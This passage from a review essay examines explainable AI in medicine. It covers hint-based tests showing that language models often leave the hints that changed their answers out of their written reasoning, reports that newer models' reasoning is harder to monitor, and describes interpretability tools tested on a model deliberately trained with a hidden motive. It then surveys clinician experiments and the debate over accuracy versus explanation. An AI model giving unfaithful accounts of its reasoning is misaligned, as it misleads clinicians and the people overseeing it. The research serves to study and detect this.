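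They also tended to prefer explanations that fitted their own view of the patient, so their preferences measure plausibility. Even the match with the alarm is a poor guide to faithfulness, because the system made its prediction earlier and may have used other information. The list without the vital sign could have described the computation more accurately.

### What language models write about their answers

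Language models such as ChatGPT explain themselves in fluent prose. They produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the question and everything written so far. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Because this reasoning comes first, it can affect the answer, unlike a heat map or an explanation written afterward.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is not necessarily faithful, because much of the network's computation never appears in words. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to reach the answer, as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. It also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after the answer is settled.

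Researchers use planted hints to measure whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

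In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in their reasoning in 70% of them. Rates ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and model size made little difference. Models acknowledged the hint least often (36%) when they were told they had chosen that option before, and most often (79%) when they were told it came from a stolen answer key. The rate for a professor's opinion was 54%. That hint is the most relevant to medicine, because a doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia" into a question gives the model a very similar one.

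These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The standard alone can change the result substantially. A language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor hint put acknowledgement at 54%, while a looser procedure that accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", put it at 97%. In many cases, then, the reasoning probably mentioned the professor but gave other grounds for the answer.

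What a doctor learns also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning or only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87% of the models' reasoning but in only 29% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. Much of it could instead arise because short answers leave out most of the reasoning, but a doctor who reads only the answer misses the hint either way.

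In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When a single false sentence hinted at a wrong answer, they chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time, usually with a medical-sounding justification. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in 51% of cases. All three models are now more than a generation old.

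The same researchers ran a deletion test, blanking out one element of the stated reasoning at a time and asking again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive the answer, but the remaining reasons could also have been enough to support it, just as a patient with five signs of pneumonia could still be diagnosed from four. They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, even though accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. The claim compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that they spoiled. ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so deletions could correct a larger share than they spoiled and still lower accuracy.

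*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) scored several models' explanations on 150 exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less causally faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. This result is open to a similar doubt, because if many clues point to the correct answer, no single clue will seem to have caused it. Even so, it shows that accuracy can't substitute for a test of faithfulness.

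All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning, and considers the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues the closest attempt so far to fill it. No equivalent test exists yet for free-text answers or for patients whose condition develops over weeks.

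### Reading the network itself

If a model's own account is unreliable, one could try to examine the model's internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability once hoped to take a network apart and read it as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes why this is hard. Networks represent more patterns than they have neurons, so each neuron contributes to several patterns. Even after researchers separate the patterns, large weights can connect two that never occur together, and these connections look like part of the mechanism but do nothing useful.

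Two leading groups have moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Google DeepMind's team turned to practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

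Lindsey is more hopeful about translating internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at one moment, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, on the theory that the numbers can be recovered only from a description that contains the right information.

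The theory is incomplete because, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful. Training does not penalize a false phrase if it helps the second copy rebuild the numbers. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as quotations that were never in the text. Anthropic's researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they cannot check statements about the model's reasoning this way, so they look for recurring themes and seek confirmation by other methods.

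They also tested the method on a model they had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions helped, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on similar tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

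In related academic work, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put a model's layer-by-layer computation into words and train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where written reasoning becomes unfaithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). Little of this work applies directly to a mammography tool. For example, Anthropic's method trains copies of the model being explained to write the descriptions, and a network that only reads scans cannot produce text.

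### What each kind of explanation can support

Post hoc explanations are most useful to developers, because developers can tolerate many of them being wrong. If heat maps for a few hundred scans repeatedly highlight the corner where one hospital prints its name, an engineer can cover the corner, run the scans again and see whether the outputs change. The heat maps only need to show the engineer what to test. Babic and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, also list finding faults among the main benefits of explanations. Shapley values, imitations, similar cases and descriptions of internal activity can all be used in the same way.

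A doctor checking one output doesn't have a few hundred scans to test or time to run experiments. A heat map can give her a reason to doubt the tool, for instance if the bright patch lies outside the breast. A patch over the lump reassures her much less, because she would probably have looked there anyway and the map doesn't show how the network interpreted it. If the tool shows her similar cases, she can examine them using her own expertise. A language model's reasoning is useful where it contains claims she can verify, such as a drug interaction or a blood result in the notes. She should check those claims directly rather than treat the reasoning as a record of how the model decided. Only an interpretable model lets her follow every step from the patient's features to the output.

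Justifying a decision to a patient is different again, because the patient mostly wants to know why she needs a biopsy. "This lump has a ragged edge and has grown since last year" is a good answer if it is true, even if the network responded to something else. The doctor can give it on her own authority once she has confirmed it on the scans. "The computer flagged you because the lump has grown" is a claim about the system, and with an opaque tool the doctor usually cannot tell whether it is true.

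## What explanations do to people's decisions

An AI tool's explanation can change a doctor's decision whether or not it accurately describes how the tool reached its advice. Researchers measure this effect by giving some people the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then comparing their decisions.

### The test an explanation should pass

An explanation should help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. At a minimum, it should increase acceptance of correct advice more than it increases acceptance of incorrect advice, where accepting advice means giving the same final answer as the tool. Ideally, it would reduce acceptance of incorrect advice.

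Explanations can fail this test and still improve average accuracy. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept whatever it outputs. Accuracy rises by 10 points on the 80% of cases where the tool is right and falls by 10 points on the rest, for a net gain of 8 − 2 = 6 points. People have learned nothing about which outputs to trust, and a sign on the wall telling them to agree more often would have worked as well. For any tool of this kind:

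$$\text{change in accuracy}=p\,\Delta a_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,\Delta a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here p is the share of outputs that are right, and the two Δa terms are the changes in how often people accept right and wrong advice. If a tool were right 80% of the time, and explanations raised acceptance of its right advice by 5 points and of its wrong advice by 15, decision accuracy would rise by 4 − 3 = 1 point. Errors count less in this average as the tool gets more accurate, even though a person checks the tool in order to catch them.

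### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, reported results separately for right and wrong advice. They gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of them correct. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had answered 73.4% of such questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test, so most of them could gain from the model's advice.

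Each student divided 100 points among the five drugs, saw the advice and then divided the points again. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right drug. In a 2×2 design, half the students saw GPT-4o's reasoning, and within each half, some saw a single recommendation while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Accuracy was the share of points a student put on the right drug after seeing the advice.

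| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| All cases, weighted by how often the advice was right | 68.0% | 71.3% | +3.3 |

The net effect of the explanations is a gain of about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). A student who always put all 100 points on the model's choice would have scored 100% when the model was right, zero when it was wrong and 73.4% overall. Explanations moved students towards that pattern both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Students improved mainly because they followed the model more closely, and they still did slightly worse than the model.

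Most of the harm from explanations was to students whose first choice was right. When the advice was wrong, these students kept 35.7% of their points on the right drug if they saw no explanation, but 21.3% if they saw one. When the advice was right, explanations helped students whose first choice was wrong, who ended with 88.4% of their points on the right drug instead of 74.6%. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, including when the advice was wrong.

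### Why wrong advice can be just as persuasive

Khanna and colleagues attribute these results to the fact that a language model generates reasons to support its answer, with no separate access to the truth, so the reasons may sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. A student who takes a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy will give the advice extra weight in both cases.

Suppose a student has no idea which drug is right and puts 20% on each. The model is right 73% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, about 6.75% on each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, says she should now put 73% on the recommended drug. If a persuasive explanation doubles the weight she gives the advice, she puts this much on it instead:

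$$\frac{0.2\times0.73\times2}{0.2\times0.73\times2+0.8\times0.0675}\approx0.84$$

She ends up at 84% whichever drug the model recommended. The students' actual changes of mind fit this account fairly well. Those who saw explanations moved their points as if the model were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%, so students somewhat overrated the model even when it gave no reasons.

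This account assumes that right and wrong explanations are equally persuasive. That may be true of how they sound, but it is less likely to be true of what they contain. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists rated AI explanations of chest X-rays, and explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information. A reader who knows the subject could use that difference. In Khanna's sample case, the explanation repeats the patient's blood results accurately and then argues for a particular drug. Any student can check the blood results against the case, but only one who knows the treatment guidelines can judge the argument.

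The experiment has other limits. The participants were students answering exam questions, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask, and all the advice came from one model that is now several generations old. Khanna and colleagues also conclude that probabilities make matters worse, because explanations took 6.6 points off the right drug when wrong advice came with probabilities and 3.1 when it did not. But without explanations, students who saw probabilities had put more points on the right drug when the model's first choice was wrong, probably because the second drug shown was sometimes the right one. They still put more on it with explanations (11.6% against 7.3%).

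The paper's policy conclusions need more caution. It recommends giving explanations selectively, for instance only to less able doctors, and estimates a gain of 4.7 points, but that figure covers only the half of the students who would receive explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving explanations to everyone. The paper also values universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year, but its own inputs (3.3% of 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 an error) give about $182 billion.

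The paper also describes the European Union's AI Act loosely, as mandating explanations for high-risk systems. The article of the Act it cites requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which does not clearly require a written reason with every output.

### Who can resist a wrong explanation

If checking an explanation takes knowledge, experts should resist wrong ones better than the public does. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI tool was right about ten of them.

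Everyone saw the tool's answer and its stated confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model. A separate image network made the diagnosis, and the language model then wrote reasons for it. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the language model wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match.

| Shown with the tool's answer | Change in accuracy when the tool was right (points) | Change in accuracy when it was wrong (points) |
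|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes are also changes in how often people accepted the tool's answer. Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation raised acceptance by 4.8 points when the tool was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so it failed the test. It still had the largest average gain in accuracy of the four, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare answer, because the tool was right five times as often as it was wrong. A company that measured only average accuracy might well have chosen it.

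In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. The tool raised the accuracy of their first guess by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely lowered it, whatever explanation came with the advice. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the tool against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

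That is plausible, but the doctors' results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Without the tool, only 11.5% of their first guesses were right, so there were very few correct answers for wrong advice to change. They also didn't follow much of the tool's correct advice. Even with its help, their first guess was right only about a third of the time, while the tool was right about four times in five.

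Doctors improved on their first guesses by 25.8 points with only the answer and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27, meaning that one at least as large would occur about a quarter of the time if explanations had no effect). Written explanations did help in one way, by making doctors' confidence match their accuracy better than it did without the tool.

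A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task, which keeps the difficulty constant. The students relied on the tool more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the idea that experience protects people from relying on it too much, although the students may also have had better reason to defer to it if they knew less.

### Seeing the advice first

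Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the tool's answer. Some made their own diagnosis first and then saw the answer. Others saw it from the start, made a decision, and then reconsidered with the answer hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, both among members of the public and among doctors.

The researchers nevertheless warn that people defer more when they see the advice first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account of the study from Xu's university department, describes doctors as "noticeably more likely to defer" in that case. The share of deferential participants rose most, by 19 percentage points, among doctors who saw written explanations. But the 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so that increase amounts to roughly four people.

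The measure is also doubtful. Participants counted as deferential if the tool was also right about every image they got right. Doctors working alone were right only 11.5% of the time, so many would have met this criterion without deferring. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Only one tested the order of advice, and its clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. The two results need not conflict. If a tool is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their average score, even if they also miss more of the tool's errors as a result.

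A good argument still exists for having doctors make a diagnosis before they see the tool's answer. A second opinion adds most when its errors are independent of the first, as in the earlier fracture example, and a doctor who has already seen the answer is less likely to form an independent view. If she records her own diagnosis first, the hospital can also check later how often she changed it for the worse after seeing the tool's answer. This argument does not depend on the weak evidence about deference, but it assumes that doctors have time for a proper first reading.

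### Written reasons and heat maps

The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues compared written and visual explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of help: the tool's suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a written explanation, a heat map or both. The researchers chose the images so that the tool was right on 70% of them.

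Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the tool was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the written explanation of a wrong suggestion was relatively correct in its details, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the tool than if they had seen no explanation.

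Explanations helped people when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. People could take a poor explanation as a warning that a suggestion was wrong, and a good one as support for a correct suggestion. In such cases, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality did not match, for example when a sound description accompanied a wrong diagnosis, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

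Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also thought the heat-map tool was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same network made the suggestions for both. A hospital that chose its tool by staff preference would probably choose written explanations, the kind that misled participants most.

Heat maps have failed in other settings, however. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a misplaced bright patch alerts clinicians to a faulty tool, in a 2023 *JAMA* study summarised in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure, with chest X-rays and a tool's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate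 tool improved this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them.

The researchers also built deliberately biased tools. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased tools lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps did not restore it. Even when the heat maps showed the tool's error, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it.

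Attention may explain part of the difference between the two studies. After every image, Kayser and colleagues asked participants how useful the explanation had been in judging whether the tool was right, partly to make them engage with it. They also doubled the pay of the best performers. A busy doctor has no such prompt and may glance at a heat map without asking why the bones are bright. Jabbour also pointed out that clinicians have to understand what a heat map is meant to show before they can draw conclusions from it.

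### Showing where the advice came from

Some tools combine several kinds of evidence, such as scans, blood tests and medical history. Showing what each source suggests might help people spot an error, because disagreement between sources could be a warning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by asking 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 used-car advertisements were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time.

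One group of 60 saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, a third saw a written explanation, and the fourth saw everything. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the fourth. Between these two groups, acceptance of right advice rose 9.6 points, from 67.8% to 77.4%, but acceptance of wrong advice also rose 8.4 points, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from people agreeing with the advice more often.

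Written explanations did slightly better on the test than separate verdicts. They raised acceptance by 4.7 points when the advice was right and 2.3 points when it was wrong, but the difference between those two increases was small enough to be due to chance. Separate verdicts raised acceptance by 4.9 points when the advice was right and 6.1 points when it was wrong.

The separate verdicts influenced people only when the verdicts matched. Mishra and colleagues chose the advertisements so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants could not have known this, and outside the laboratory agreement often does suggest that an answer is right. Their indifference to disagreement is more troubling for medicine, where doctors would normally look again if a scan suggested cancer and a blood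 test did not.

### Differences between clinicians

Averaging results across people can hide as much variation as averaging across cases. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a pregnancy by eye from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days when they were given a model's estimate.

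The researchers then added an explanation that showed which parts of the new scan the model had compared with parts of earlier ones. The model worked by making these comparisons, so the explanation revealed something of its actual method. The average error fell again, to 14.3 days, but such a small change among ten people could easily be due to chance, and some participants became less accurate. One participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

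Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved. Their answers can help in deciding whether to keep showing explanations to a particular person, but they come too late for choosing whom to show them to. The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days on average, so most participants would have done better to copy it.

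A larger study found a small average benefit and similar variation between participants. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations, on a measure that weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The study's 2024 preprint reports no link between experience and the size of the improvement. Xu's study did find a contrast between doctors and students, but dermatologists differ much less in their knowledge of skin than doctors and students do.

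*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier paper on a system of this kind, found that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the tool. Neither result shows that explanations improved decisions. Khanna's students also became more confident, even when the model had just misled them.

Adding detail did not always improve clinicians' accuracy or trust either in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024). The study gave 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images and advice from a model that was 81% accurate. They first worked alone, then saw, in order, the model's diagnosis, its probabilities, the tumour's estimated location, and the model's confidence in that location. Everyone went through the stages in the same order,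 so practice or fatigue could have masked some effects. Probabilities and locations are also closer to extra output than to reasons for the diagnosis.

### What holds across studies

Thirteen of the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues measured how explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones. According to Mishra and colleagues, a meta-analysis, which pools results instead of counting studies, similarly found that AI advice improves people's performance but that explanations add nothing further on average.

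Studies conflict partly because the tools they tested differ in accuracy. Given the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured, explanations would raise the average accuracy of decisions if the tool is right more than 44% of the time and lower it if the tool is right less often. One experiment could therefore find a benefit and another a harm, even if people responded to explanations in the same way in both. This is a strong reason to report results for right and wrong advice separately, as 13 of the 45 studies did in some form.

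When researchers separate right advice from wrong advice, they find that wrong advice almost always lowers performance and that explanations often add to the damage, as they did in three studies in the review. But two studies found that clinicians trusted a tool less when it explained a wrong answer, which is what a good explanation should achieve. Outside medicine, explanations also helped in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants who saw which features mattered most to the tool accepted right advice more often and overrode wrong advice no less often.

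Expertise accounts for some of the remaining variation. In two studies in the review, experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations helped experts when the tool's confidence in its answer was low but did not help non-experts. Experts also have less room to improve because they already get more cases right, so a small average effect among them does not mean that they ignored what they were shown.

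There is much less evidence about daily practice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. Three used language models, which produced the most persuasive explanations in Xu and Khanna's experiments. None gave clinicians feedback on how their decisions had turned out, so none could show whether people learn to recognise misleading explanations after being misled a few times.

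## Whether proven accuracy is enough without an explanation

If explanations can make wrong advice as persuasive as right advice, a hospital might do better to ignore the explanations and ask only for proof that a tool works. The philosopher Alex John London defended this position for medicine in 2019, and much of the later debate responds to him.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

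London begins by contrasting medicine with engineering. A structural engineer can explain why an arch will hold a given load, because the relevant science is fairly complete. Medical knowledge has far more gaps. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without knowing for certain how it works.

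Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinol for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer than those who did not.

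Doctors' judgement can be opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, a doctor has to guess how far the results apply. She may not be able to say what she based the guess on, and an equally qualified colleague might guess differently.

London concludes that tested accuracy should outrank explanation wherever knowledge of causes is incomplete. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote and dispute in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. The phrase is strong, but lower accuracy does lead to deaths. If a hospital chose an interpretable model that found 40 of every 50 ill people over an opaque one that found 45, five more of every 50 would go home untreated.

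London sets demanding conditions. He would limit each tool to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions. Developers would have to test it on data from several settings, not just one set of images, and find out where it becomes inaccurate. They would also have to run trials that compare its effect on patients with that of ordinary care, and keep checking the tool once it is in use.

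### When a reliable process justifies belief

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that if a process gives trustworthy results most of the time, someone can be justified in believing its output even when nobody can trace how it was produced. This view is called computational reliabilism. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. An oncologist who knows that the program is reliable has good reason to believe a dose is right, even if she can't follow the calculation. If the program were unreliable and happened to give the right dose, she would be right only by luck.

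They accept four kinds of evidence of reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the thing being modelled or a quirk of the model
- a record of successes and failures in earlier use
- expert knowledge.

Buijsman uses the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces to show why expert knowledge matters. The program might do well on a technical test, but experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality, so the program would not count as reliable.

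Durán and Jongsma also question whether explanations solve the problem. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to an untested heat map, but a weaker one to a method that has passed tests of faithfulness, because Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a tested process can justify belief. The objection does not apply to an interpretable model, which needs no second program to explain it.

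Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is also unclear. They say reliabilism does not require it, but elsewhere call it necessary for establishing reliability, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

A more serious difficulty is that "most of the time" describes an average, and a tool can do much worse on some patients, as the fracture tool did. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability varies between hospitals, and note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, performed differently in New York and Copenhagen. But a doctor still needs to know how reliable a tool is for her patient, and reliabilism does not provide a way to find out.

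A justified belief in a prediction also doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both doctors can accept the prediction and put safety first. They differ on how to weigh a preventable infection against unnecessary treatment, which can't be determined from the program's accuracy.

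### The pneumonia model

London and his critics discuss a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the researchers decided against using their most accurate models.

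Those models were neural networks. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and their care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that these patients probably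 also noticed breathing problems sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. Because the hospitals gave patients with asthma intensive care, their records show only the 5% death rate. A network trained on those records would rate these patients as low risk, and it would score well when tested on other records from the same hospitals, because those patients had received intensive care too. If doctors then used the rating to send patients with asthma home, 20% of them would die.

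The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the asthma rule because the simpler model had, but nobody found the rule in the network itself. They knew several ways to correct this error, such as training a new network without the patients who had asthma. But they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns they did not know about. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk because they also received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

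Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up the effects on risk of each feature and a few pairs of features, all of which can be shown as graphs. Like the old models, it treated asthma as protective, but it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana lists heart disease as another example and suspects that all these patients received faster or more intensive care. The rule-based model had not revealed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so people who check one model by reading another can miss problems, even when both learned from the same data.

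Caruana concludes that it can be dangerous to use a model nobody understands, however well it does in tests. London thinks the problem was how the model was going to be used. The network predicted how likely patients were to die given the care they usually received, and may have done so correctly, but the hospital needed to know how likely they were to die without that care. Treatment affects every patient's outcome, so removing one strange rule would not turn the network's predictions into estimates of the risk without care. Caruana accepts part of this argument, pointing out that an insurer estimating future costs would want a model that included the asthma pattern.

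Their remedies differ. London would test the tool on the decision it was meant to support. That test could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had gone home and died. The researchers found the problem by reading the rules, which endangered no one. But this worked because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous, and they might have accepted a false rule that sounded plausible. The researchers could also have found the problem without reading any model, by asking how doctors had treated the patients in the records. A hospital can ask that question, read the model if possible, and then run a much safer trial.

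### What patients and doctors lose without reasons

Some arguments for explanations would apply even if opaque systems gave equally good results. Buijsman collects several that concern a person's ability to influence decisions about their own life. A patient may want to challenge a diagnosis because the system used an incorrect record or reasoned badly from a correct one. The patient needs to know what data the system used to challenge the record, and needs an explanation to challenge the reasoning. Buijsman also cites Chan's argument that doctors can't fully respect patients' dignity and autonomy unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation.

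An opaque recommendation may also conceal a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. It may favour a longer life over one with less pain, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell. Durán and Jongsma would have such a program rank several suitable treatments, so that the patient can choose after discussing the risks with a doctor. This would help, but the ranking would still reflect someone's priorities. Developers could address much of the remaining problem by disclosing what they trained the program to maximise, without explaining each output.

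Doctors also have to justify their decisions. Durán and Jongsma compare opaque software to an MRI scanner, which doctors use responsibly without being able to explain fully how it works. But a doctor can point to the tumour on the scanner's image. If a program outputs only "malignant" and she can't confirm it by other means, her only justification is the program's record on other patients.

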